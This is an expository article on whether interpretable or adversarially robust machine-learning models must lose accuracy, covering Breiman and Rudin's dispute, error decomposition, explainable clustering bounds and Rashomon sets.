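# The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability or robustness in machine learning

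## How accuracy, transparency and robustness are measured, and where a gap can come from

Machine learning fits a program, the model, to a set of examples so that it can predict something about new cases, such as whether a borrower will default or which digit appears in a photograph. People usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. They may also want to understand how the model reaches a prediction (interpretability), or want its predictions to stay the same when the input changes slightly (robustness). Researchers have often found that models with either property are less accurate than models without it, and they call this a trade-off. They disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable.

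Breiman (2001) made a well-known case against readable models by comparing two methods he had helped develop. A decision tree is a chart of questions that ends in a prediction. Breiman gave it an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and takes a majority vote. He gave it an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On all ten data sets he tried, the forest made fewer errors on test cases than the single tree. The gap was wide for recognising letters of the alphabet (3.4% against 12.4%) and narrow for diabetes (24.2% against 25.3%). He argued that accurate prediction generally needs complex methods, and called this conflict with simplicity the "Occam dilemma", after the maxim that simpler is better. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

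DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later illustrated the same idea in its programme on explainable AI with a chart of learning performance against explainability. Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees are at the readable, inaccurate end. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha call the chart a "notional graph" and write that there seems to be an inherent tension between performance and explainability.

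Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the necessary trade-off a myth. She pointed out that nobody had made the chart of this trade-off from data and that its axes have no units. It is also unclear which algorithms such a chart should compare, since setting a tree algorithm from 1984 against a deep network from 2018 would hardly be a fair test. Her claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because it mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or number of past arrests. On such data, she wrote, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Her objection to the chart is sound, but it does not address Breiman's evidence from ten data sets, which needs a separate answer.

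A similar dispute exists over robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. However, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that when differently labelled inputs are far enough apart, some classifier is both fully accurate and fully robust to small enough changes.

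### What the two accuracy scores measure

Let $D$ be the source of the data, a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs from that source that a model $f$ classifies correctly:

$$\text{standard accuracy}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

Nobody can check every case the source might produce, so researchers estimate this number on a test set, a batch of cases they keep out of training. Accuracy on the training data would make the model look better than it is because, as Breiman noted, a model with too many adjustable numbers can overfit, matching its training examples more closely than it will match new ones.

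Robust accuracy requires a further choice, the set $\Delta$ of changes that an adversary may make to an input:

$$\text{robust accuracy}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\big]$$

Tsipras and colleagues use the most common set of allowed changes, $\Delta$, which contains every change $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$. For an image, this can mean that each pixel may become lighter or darker by at most $\varepsilon$. They define both training goals using a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Ordinary training tries to make $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)]$ small, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Robust training tries to make $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)]$ small. The usual method is adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the most damaging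 change to each example and adjusts the model to withstand it.

A model's robust accuracy can never exceed its standard accuracy, because the allowed changes include making no change at all. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an allowed change to push them across. A model with 95% standard and 60% robust accuracy thus has 5 points of natural error and 35 of boundary error. A trade-off would mean that, of two models, the one with higher robust accuracy must have lower standard accuracy, so the gap within a single model is not evidence of one.

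A robust accuracy figure means little unless $\Delta$ is also given, because a classifier that withstands faint pixel noise may fail when someone rotates the picture. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right set of changes depends on the field of use. Testers usually cannot try every change in $\Delta$, so they run an attack that looks for a harmful one, and a weak attack makes the measured robust accuracy of a fragile model too high. Later work showed that many proposed robust training methods were ineffective.

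### Interpretability has no agreed scale

An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree or a sum of one-variable curves. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe how to train one as a problem of minimisation under constraints:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\cdot\text{Penalty}(f)\quad\text{subject to a constraint on } f$$

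Here $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the training examples and $\mathcal{F}$ is the model class, the set of functions that training can select from. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to read, and $C$ sets how much accuracy on the training examples the user will give up for a model that is easier to read.

A post-hoc explanation is an approximate account of an opaque model, made after training. It does not change the model and so does not reduce its accuracy, which is why the disputed trade-off concerns only models that a person can read directly. The explanation can, however, be wrong. Rudin observes that if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. In her example, most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race, but all three are correlated in the data. A substitute model that explicitly uses race could therefore reproduce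 most of the predictions and still misdescribe how the original computes them.

There is no unit for how readable a model is that compares to a percentage of correct answers. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz regard interpretability as specific to each field and doubt that one definition can serve every purpose. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) report that the trade-off is still disputed, partly because there is no objective measure. They ask people to rate how well they understand each input variable on a five-point scale. Gunning and Aha hold that only experiments with users can show whether an explanation works.

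Most studies measure interpretability by counting parts of the model. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual counts: the non-zero coefficients in a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs), the splits in a tree, and the groups in a clustering. Counting a tree's leaves, or end points, is equivalent to counting its splits, since a tree of yes-or-no questions has one more leaf than it has splits. For a neural network, the corresponding count is the size of a circuit, the part of the network that carries out one particular task. Once a study has chosen a measure, it can define the trade-off with accuracy by finding the lowest error that any model reaches at each permitted level of complexity and seeing how that error falls as the limit rises.

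Two models with the same number of splits or terms may not be equally easy to read. Bertsimas and colleagues drew two trees that tell two species of iris apart by petal size. Each tree has three splits and misclassifies two flowers. In one, the first split already separates most of the flowers, while in the other it separates them badly and makes sense only alongside the rest of the tree. They also fitted a formula that predicts a child's age, with a coefficient of 2.12 for height and −0.94 for weight. With both terms, the mean squared error is 0.25. A reader who starts with the weight term alone would conclude that heavier children are younger, and would have an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no terms.

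Whether accuracy trades off against interpretability depends partly on how interpretability is measured. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity (using few terms), above all in extremely small models, but they deny that there is evidence of a general trade-off with interpretability. Both statements can be true if interpretability means whatever helps the people in a given field. But this looser definition makes it hard to test whether a general trade-off exists.

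### Four sources of error

Suppose a readable model does score lower than an opaque one. To find out why, it helps to split a model's error into parts. Let $R(f)$ be the error of $f$ on the source $D$, that is, one minus its standard accuracy. Four functions matter. The best conceivable classifier is $f^*$, and the best member of the model class is $f_{\mathcal{F}}$. The member with the lowest error on the $n$ training examples is $f_n$, and the one that the training procedure actually returns is $\tilde f_n$. Then

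$$R(\tilde f_n)=\underbrace{R(f^*)}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{F}})-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\tilde f_n)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Everything on the right cancels except $R(\tilde f_n)$, so the equation holds without any assumption about the data. *A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) gives the last three terms in this form. Jiao, Wu and colleagues still organise their review of the theory in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) around the same three terms.

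Irreducible error arises when the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. If two patients have identical records and only one falls ill, no function of the records can predict both outcomes correctly. Approximation error arises when even the best model in the class misses part of the pattern. Estimation error arises because training chooses a model using a finite sample, which a worse model may happen to fit better. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the model in the class that best fits the sample. This term can be negative, because the model that best fits the sample is seldom the best model for the source of the data.

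Some invented figures, in percentage points of error, show how the terms combine.

| Model and training set | Irreducible | Approximation | Estimation | Optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree, 500 examples | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Large network, 500 examples | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 19 |
| Small tree, 500,000 examples | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Large network, 500,000 examples | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

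On a fixed distribution, the best model that satisfies a constraint cannot outperform the best unconstrained model. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the subset of the model class $\mathcal{F}$ that satisfies the constraint, the best model in $\mathcal{C}$ is also in $\mathcal{F}$, so the best model in $\mathcal{F}$ is at least as good. This holds for any constraint, such as "at most twenty leaves" or "robust accuracy of at least 80%".

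The proof does not cover the models that people actually train. With 500 examples, the small tree in the table does better because its lower estimation error outweighs its approximation error. Tsipras and colleagues found this pattern with robustness. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually the robust models had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones. In forecasting, *Psychological AI* cites a review of 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in which complexity raised the error by 27% on average. That figure needs careful interpretation because forecasters often work in conditions that change over time, whereas the proof assumes fixed conditions.

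Rudin's best example also falls outside the proof, which holds the data fixed. Her team was predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, and on a static version of the data the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpretability led to larger gains in accuracy because people who read the models noticed faults in the records and reprocessed the data.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that a larger model class tends to have less approximation error and more estimation error, but that the equation does not imply this. Modern neural networks can have so many parameters that the usual trade-off would suggest they cannot learn, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). They do learn, so the size of a model class is a poor guide to its estimation error.

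Breiman's ten comparisons were between trained trees and trained forests, and his error rates are totals that do not show which term made the difference. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that much of the problem was the search. Breiman's tree algorithm, CART, picks its splits by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole, so the B is a grade for CART and is little evidence about the best tree of the same size. She adds that where many different models do about equally well, a readable one is likely to be among them. Her point about the search shows that Breiman's inference was too quick, but not that better trees would have closed the nine-point gap on the letters dataset.

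### Inherent, avoidable and spurious costs

An inherent gap is accuracy that no method or amount of data can recover once the constraint is in place. It equals $R(f_{\mathcal{C}})-R(f^*)$, where $\mathcal{C}$ now contains every function that meets the constraint and $f_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the best of them. An avoidable gap is accuracy lost in practice that better search, more data or a larger model would recover. A spurious gap is a lower test score that does not correspond to worse performance on the task the test stands for.

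Approximation error can be avoidable or inherent, depending on whether the requirements allow a larger model. If a network is too small to be both accurate and robust, a larger one may do better, in which case the loss was avoidable. But if the model must be a tree of at most twenty leaves, any accuracy lost to that limit is inherent. Even an avoidable loss may be hard to remove. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that the existence of an accurate and robust classifier does not imply that training can find it.

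The three kinds of gap call for different decisions. Grote and Buchholz hold that a genuine trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be met and a hard choice, meaning that each option is better in some relevant respect. An inherent gap meets the first condition, which an avoidable gap fails, at least in principle, though a hospital with 500 patient records may be unable to avoid it this year. A spurious gap fails the second condition because giving up accuracy points that reflect no real predictive skill is not a hard choice.

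### How data mislead

One way a model can learn something false is by picking up chance patterns in the training sample. In a few hundred records, for example, patients born on a Tuesday may happen to recover more often. A flexible model can learn this pattern, which will be absent from fresh cases. Tsipras and colleagues note that such fragile features can arise from noise alone when data are finite. The harm to the model's predictions is part of estimation error. It shows up on a test set and shrinks with more training data.

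A gap in measured accuracy can come from chance in the test sample. For a model with true accuracy $p$ and $n$ independent test cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 90% accuracy and 1,000 cases, that is about one percentage point, so two equally good models can easily score a point apart. Breiman's diabetes data had 768 cases and error rates near 25%, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, more than the 1.1-point gap between the single tree and the random forest. Testing both models on the same cases removes some of this noise, but the gap is still weak evidence that the forest is more accurate. His letters data had 5,000 test cases and a gap of 9 points, far more than chance is likely to produce.

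Artefacts of data collection are harder to catch because they are present in both the training and the test data. If one hospital photographs its sickest patients with a particular machine, traces of the machine in the images predict illness in both sets, and a model that relies on them scores well. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Rudin and colleagues describe black-box models that give the right answer for the wrong reason and then perform poorly in practice. A model that cannot use the shortcut, because it is simpler or more robust, scores lower on the same test, so simplicity or robustness wrongly appears to reduce accuracy. The choice of cases can also inflate a score. Rudin and colleagues cite a model for in vitro fertilisation with a high AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The sample contained many obvious cases, which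 almost any model would have ranked correctly, and a larger sample with the same mix would have given a similarly inflated AUC.

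## When a simple model cannot express the pattern, and when its limits help

Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is yes, a pattern called exclusive-or, and that all four input combinations are equally likely. There is no noise, so a perfect classifier exists, and any error in the best member of a model class is approximation error.

An additive score gives points for each input separately and predicts a positive label when the total exceeds a cut-off $t$. It is the simplest kind of generalised additive model, which sums one curve per input variable. If the total is $s(x_1,x_2)=g_1(x_1)+g_2(x_2)$, then for any choice of points

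$$s(0,1)+s(1,0)=s(0,0)+s(1,1)$$

because both sides add up the same four numbers. A perfect score would need both totals on the left to exceed $t$ and both totals on the right to be $t$ or less, which the equation rules out. So at least one combination comes out wrong. Giving one point for each yes, with a cut-off of one half, gets everything right except the case where both inputs are yes. The best additive score is therefore 75% accurate, however much data there is. A decision tree that splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$ in both branches has four leaves and is always right. (A greedy tree algorithm may miss it, since neither first split improves on guessing, but that is a fault of the search.)

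Trees do badly on parity, which extends the same pattern to more bits. The parity of $k$ bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so exclusive-or is parity with $k=2$. A tree of depth less than $k$ leaves at least one bit unchecked on the way to any leaf. Flipping that bit changes the label, so the inputs that reach the leaf are split equally between the two labels. Each leaf is therefore right half the time, and the whole tree is exactly 50% accurate. A tree that checks every bit is always right but needs $2^k$ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten bits and more than a million for twenty.

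On ten bits, an additive score is more accurate than any tree of depth nine. Counting the ones and predicting "odd" whenever there are five or more is right for 638 of the 1,024 possible inputs, or 62%. Yet anyone can follow the exact rule, which is to count the ones and check whether the total is odd. Random errors in the labels would pull all these accuracies towards 50%, narrowing the gaps between them.

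An additive score can also be much simpler than a decision tree that is equally accurate. Suppose a condition is present when a patient has at least six of eleven risk factors. A score that gives one point per factor and predicts the condition at six or more points is always right and fits on a card. A decision tree can stop only once it has found six factors present or six absent, so the smallest tree that is always right has 924 leaves.

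So the loss in accuracy depends on how well the model class matches the pattern, not on interpretability itself. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the trade-off in cases where none of the accurate models is interpretable. A team that tries only additive scores on exclusive-or will find a 25-point loss in accuracy, which disappears if it also tries small trees.

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, nevertheless write that interpretable models have a "fundamental" loss of expressivity, the range of functions a model can approximate. They define one model as more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function the other can. This definition does not rank small trees against additive scores, because each can express patterns that the other cannot. They also define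 highly complex models as uninterpretable, so some of the trade-off follows from their definitions. A loss of expressivity lowers accuracy only if the model can no longer approximate the function the task needs. Their practical advice allows for this, since they often favour the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough.

### The price of explainable clustering

Exclusive-or and parity are artificial patterns. For one kind of readable model, researchers have proved how large the cost can be on any data set. The task is clustering, which divides unlabelled points into $k$ groups, as when a supermarket looks for types of customer. Each group has a centre, and a clustering is good if points lie close to their centres. If $c(x)$ is the centre for point $x$, the two usual measures of cost are

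$$\text{k-medians: }\sum_x\|x-c(x)\|_1\qquad\qquad\text{k-means: }\sum_x\|x-c(x)\|_2^2$$

In an ordinary clustering, a customer's group can depend on all the features at once. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues, 2020) instead requires a tree with exactly $k$ leaves, one per group, in which every split compares a single feature with a threshold. Any assignment then takes at most $k-1$ comparisons to explain. The k-medians cost adds up the differences along every feature, and the k-means cost adds up squared straight-line distances. For either cost, the price of explainability is the worst-case ratio between the cost of the best such tree and the cost of the best unrestricted clustering.

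Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, starts from a reference clustering produced by any standard method. It labels each point with its nearest centre, then builds the tree from the top. At each split it considers every feature and every threshold that leaves at least one centre on each side. A point counts as a mistake if the threshold separates it from its own centre, and the algorithm picks the split with the fewest mistakes. It sets the misplaced points aside and repeats the process on each side until every leaf holds one centre. In their illustration with five clusters, the four splits make 1, 2, 12 and 0 mistakes.

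If the finished tree has depth $H$, its k-medians cost is at most $2H+1$ times the reference cost, and its k-means cost is at most $8Hk+2$ times. The proof compares the cost added by misplaced points with the reference cost. Each misplaced point adds at most the distance across the box that encloses the centres at that split. If even the best threshold misplaces many points, many points must already lie far from their own centres, so the reference cost is also high. Summing over the levels of the tree gives the factor $H$. Since $H$ is at most $k-1$, the bounds grow at most in proportion to $k$ for k-medians and $k^2$ for k-means.

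*The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) gives a much better guarantee for k-medians, using a simpler method that several groups had already studied. The method picks thresholds uniformly at random from those that separate at least two centres, until every centre has its own leaf. Its expected cost is at most $1+H_{k-1}$ times the reference cost, where $H_{k-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{k-1}$ (unrelated to the depth $H$). That is a factor of 3.8 for ten clusters and 6.2 for a hundred, compared with 19 and 199 for Iterative Mistake Minimization on a tree of the greatest possible depth.

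| Cost relative to the best unrestricted clustering | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, best single threshold | at most 2 | at most 4 |
| $k$ clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues | at most order $k$ | at most order $k^2$ |
| $k$ clusters, Gupta and colleagues | at most $1+H_{k-1}$ | at most order $k\ln\ln k$ |
| $k$ clusters, hardest known data | at least about $\ln k$ | at least order $k$ |

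The upper and lower bounds for k-medians nearly match, so on the hardest data sets the loss of accuracy is inherent in using a threshold tree. To prove the lower bound, Gupta and colleagues put one centre at the origin and surround it with points, each one unit away along its own axis. The other centres sit at corners of a cube, each with many points at the same location, so any good tree must give every centre its own leaf. Separating a corner from the origin takes a threshold on some axis where the corner has the value 1. That threshold also separates the origin from the nearby point on the same axis, which ends up in a cluster with a distant centre. The corners are arranged so that no small set of axes can separate all of them from the origin, and the reassigned points increase the total distance from points to their centres by a factor of about $\ln k$.

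Most data sets are easier, but finding a tree with low clustering error can still be hard. Gupta and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of about $\tfrac12\ln k$ of the best tree's error, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A high error on a given data set may therefore come from the search failing to find a good tree. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*, reports that an AI research agent proved that a deterministic method can also reach $1+H_{k-1}$ when the number of clusters or features is fixed. No proof assistant has checked that proof.

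These ratios measure clustering cost, not loss of classification accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the difference with 20 points in ten dimensions. Ten of the points have 0 on one feature, a different one for each point, and 1 on the other nine. The other ten points follow the same pattern with −1 in place of 1. The best two clusters have a k-medians cost of 20. A single threshold can put 19 of the 20 points in the right cluster, but the misplaced point is so far from its new centre that the cost rises to 38. Misplacing 5% of the points therefore raises the cost by 90%.

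Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, note that the gap between the two measures can be more extreme. A tree can recover the true group of almost every point and still have a price that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. They also study when the price is low. Let $q$ be the separation between the hardest pair of groups to tell apart, measured along the feature that separates them best and in units of the typical spread. For $K$ equally common groups with few extreme values, their tree has a price of at most

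$$1+\frac{c_1\,q}{e^{c_2 q/(2(K-1))}-1}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ describe how quickly the groups thin out away from their centres. With five groups and both constants equal to 1, the bound is 2.8 at $q=20$ and 1.004 at $q=80$. The worst-case bound for five clusters is 3.1, so the new one only becomes useful for groups that are very far apart. Real data may be kinder than either formula. Fleissner and colleagues cite experiments in which the price was close to 1 on several real data sets.

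How much clustering quality a tree loses also depends on which trees count as explainable. If depth is limited, the loss can be infinite relative to the best clustering. For example, if the data are the origin and $k-1$ points that each lie one unit along their own axis, a tree of depth $k-1$ can give each point its own leaf and have zero error, but any shallower tree must put two points together. Loosening the limits on the tree reduces the loss. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) cites work in which trees with more than $k$ leaves have better guarantees and perform better in practice. *SpEx* (2025) cites an extended kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but adds that such a tree is arguably harder to understand. Whether the loss is inherent therefore depends on whether the user needs $k$ leaves and single-feature splits.

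### How leaving out real signal can reduce error

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited data or, for clustering, complete data. With a limited sample, a small model's lower estimation error can outweigh its approximation error. We can calculate by how much in linear regression. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 50 independent inputs, each normally distributed with variance 1, plus noise of variance 1. An analyst estimates the weights by least squares from $n$ examples.

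If a model has $p$ inputs and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated weights miss the true ones by random amounts. Because the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the extra squared error on a new case equals the sum of the squared mistakes in the weights. For normally distributed inputs, the average of this sum has an exact formula, valid when $n>p+1$:

$$\text{estimation error}=\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

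The full model has no approximation error, so its excess error, the part above the unavoidable noise, is $50/(n-51)$. Suppose the analyst instead uses only five inputs, chosen in advance, and the other 45 together contribute signal of variance 0.2. Leaving them out adds an approximation error of 0.2. The missing signal also acts as extra noise when the analyst estimates the five weights, so $\sigma^2$ rises to 1.2 and the estimation error is $1.2\times5/(n-6)=6/(n-6)$.

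| Number of examples | Excess error, 50 inputs | Excess error, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.020 | 0.264 |
| 276 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.206 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.2 |

With 100 examples, the full model has almost four times the excess error of the small one, even though every input it uses either carries real information or does no harm in principle. Their errors are equal at 276 examples. With 1,000, the small model is clearly worse, and more data cannot bring its excess error below 0.2. If the omitted signal has variance $v$, the errors are equal at $n=51+45/v$. With $v=0.05$, that would be 951 examples, and if the 45 omitted inputs were irrelevant, the small model would always have the lower error.

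The example favours the small model in two ways. First, the analyst already knew which five inputs to keep. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five inputs from 50, and an analyst who searches through them using the same 100 examples may pick inputs that only look useful by chance. Second, plain least squares is a poor way to fit 50 weights to 100 examples. Methods that shrink the weights towards zero can reduce the error while still using every input. Part of the small model's advantage therefore comes from fitting the 50-input model without shrinkage, and a well-tuned opaque model might not have the same disadvantage.

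### When enforcing interpretability raises or lowers error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, give a general account of this effect for classification. They do not define interpretability. They suppose that someone has already sorted the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ into readable and unreadable ones, and they compare training on all of $\mathcal{F}$ with training on the readable subset $\mathcal{C}$. In both cases training returns the model with the fewest errors on the sample. If $f_n$ is the model from the full class and $c_n$ the one from the readable subset, the change in error is

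$$R(c_n)-R(f_n)=\underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{C}})-R(f_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{approximation error added}}-\underbrace{\Big(\big[R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal{F}})\big]-\big[R(c_n)-R(f_{\mathcal{C}})\big]\Big)}_{\text{estimation error saved}}$$

Enforcing interpretability never reduces approximation error, so it improves accuracy only when it reduces estimation error by more than it increases approximation error. The same comparison applies to the regression example, where the added approximation error is always 0.2. The reduction in estimation error falls from 0.96 at 100 examples to 0.05 at 1,000, so accuracy improves at 100 examples but worsens at 1,000.

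Dziugaite and colleagues use the VC dimension to bound how much a restriction to readable models can reduce estimation error. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. With high probability, estimation error is at most of order $\sqrt{\text{VC dimension}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. If $n$ is far larger than the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, there is almost no estimation error to remove, so the readable model is either less accurate or about equally accurate. With fewer examples, the readable model may be more accurate, but this isn't guaranteed, because the VC dimension describes the worst possible data. On an actual source of data, even a class with an infinite VC dimension may be easy to learn, and then a restriction reduces estimation error only a little.

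Estimation error can also shrink more slowly for a smaller class of models than for a larger one. When the larger class contains a model with almost no error, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to $C/n$, where $C$ measures the capacity of the class and $n$ is the number of training examples. If the best model in the smaller, readable class makes appreciable errors, the usual bound on that class's estimation error shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$. Ignoring constants, the bound at 10,000 examples is 0.01 for a larger class with capacity 100 and about 0.03 for a readable class with capacity 10.

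A toy example shows that this is not just an artifact of the bounds. Suppose 51% of cases are positive, the readable models are "always yes" and "always no", and the full class adds one model that is always right. With 100 examples, training on the full class will practically always find the perfect model, while training on the readable pair will pick "always no", the worse of the two, more than a third of the time. The restriction therefore adds both approximation error and estimation error.

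Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case where a readable model is accurate but too hard to find. Consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each part is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "fever and cough and no vaccination". Even when such a rule fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can always learn one unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. However, every such rule can be rewritten as a long list of three-way alternatives that must all hold, and an efficient algorithm can learn it in this form. With $d$ yes-or-no inputs there are up to $(2d)^3$ possible alternatives, or 64,000 for 20 inputs. Learning the longer form needs more examples, with a bound that grows as $d^3$ instead of $d$, and the result may be far too long to read. The accuracy that a team loses by insisting on the short form is optimisation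 error, since a perfect short rule exists.

This account depends on treating interpretability as a fixed subset of models. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out disagreements between readers and explanations of single predictions. They also require the judgement of what is readable to be independent of the training sample. A limit of twenty leaves meets this requirement, but a doctor's judgement does not if she rejects the fitted model because one weight has an implausible sign. A different sample would have produced different weights and perhaps a different verdict. The class of models she might accept across all possible samples could be much larger than the class she accepts for this one, so the expected reduction in estimation error may not appear. Dziugaite and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

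In practice, teams often compare unrelated methods, such as a small tree and an additive model with hundreds of curves, rather than a model class and its subset. If the opaque class does not contain the readable one, its approximation error is not guaranteed to be lower. On exclusive-or, for example, the four-leaf tree would beat the additive model at any sample size. The formula also holds the data fixed, so it cannot account for gains like the one Rudin's team made on the New York grid by correcting the records.

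When the assumption holds, the benefit has little to do with whether people can read the model. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that conclusions that hold for any subset of models are consequences of constrained learning in general. A restriction that nobody could interpret would reduce estimation error just as well if it left an equally small class with an equally good best model. The five-input regression predicts better with 100 examples because it has fewer weights to estimate, and would do so even if nobody knew what the five inputs meant.

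## Why noisy outcomes often leave room for simple, accurate models

Rudin's reply to Breiman relies partly on the fact that many different models often do about equally well on the same data. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. He used it to argue that a model that fits the data may still be wrong about how the data arose. Rudin and several co-authors have since argued that when many models do well, some of them are usually simple, and that noise (randomness in the labels) tends to increase the number of good models.

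### The Rashomon set and the packing argument

Let $\hat R(f)$ be the share of training examples that a model $f$ gets wrong, and let $f_n$ again be the model in the class $\mathcal{F}$ with the fewest training errors. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a chosen margin $\theta$ of the lowest:

$$\text{Rash}(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \hat R(f)\le\hat R(f_n)+\theta\}$$

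Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon ratio as the share of the class that belongs to this set:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{|\text{Rash}(\mathcal{F},\theta)|}{|\mathcal{F}|}$$

For a class with infinitely many models, volumes replace counts. The "true" Rashomon set uses error on the distribution the data come from instead of training error, but nobody can compute it in practice.

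Suppose a label is the exclusive-or of two yes-or-no inputs, and the sample contains each of the four input combinations equally often. There are 16 possible rules, because each combination can receive either label. One rule is perfect and four others get a single combination wrong, so with $\theta=0.25$ the Rashomon set has five members and the ratio is 5/16. One of the five is "positive if either input is yes", which an additive score can express. With any margin below 0.25, only the exact rule remains. A simple model can therefore belong to a Rashomon set merely because the margin is wide.

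Semenova, Rudin and Parr compare a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. For example, the complex class could be all linear models, and the simpler class could be scoring systems, which are linear models with only a few whole-number weights. They also need a measure of distance between two models, which for classifiers can be the share of inputs on which the models disagree.

Their argument has two premises. The first is that a large Rashomon set contains entire balls of models. A ball of radius $r$ is a central model together with every other model in the complex class within distance $r$ of it. The second premise is that every model in the Rashomon set is within distance $r$ of some model from the simpler class. The simple model near a ball's central model is therefore in that ball, and so in the Rashomon set. This means its training error is within $\theta$ of the lowest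 error in the complex class.

We can find a minimum number of simple models by placing as many balls of radius $r$ as possible in the Rashomon set, with their centres more than $2r$ apart. These balls cannot overlap, so each contains a different simple model. The greatest number of balls that fit is the packing number, and the Rashomon set contains at least that many simple models. The proof also assumes a smooth loss, so that two models at distance $r$ differ in loss by at most $Kr$ for some constant $K$. Without smoothness, a simple model could be very close to a good one and still have a much higher loss.

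The conclusion that an accurate simple model exists depends mostly on the premise that simple models lie close to good complex ones. Suppose every good complex model has a simple neighbour that disagrees with it on at most 2% of inputs. Then the best complex model has such a neighbour, which is at most two percentage points less accurate. This follows even if the Rashomon set contains only the best model. A larger set gives the user more simple models to choose from. It can also help when simple models are further away, because it may contain one at a distance where smoothness alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. But anyone who doubts that an accurate simple model exists will also doubt that simple models lie close to all the good complex ones.

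Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) defend the premise in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They point out that decision trees can approximate any function, and that any boosted tree model (a sum of many small trees) is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But both facts concern trees of unlimited size, and the tree needed can be very large. Computing the parity of ten bits, for example, takes a tree with 1,024 leaves. Their better evidence is the experience that a tree of depth about five often matches a boosted model on tabular data.

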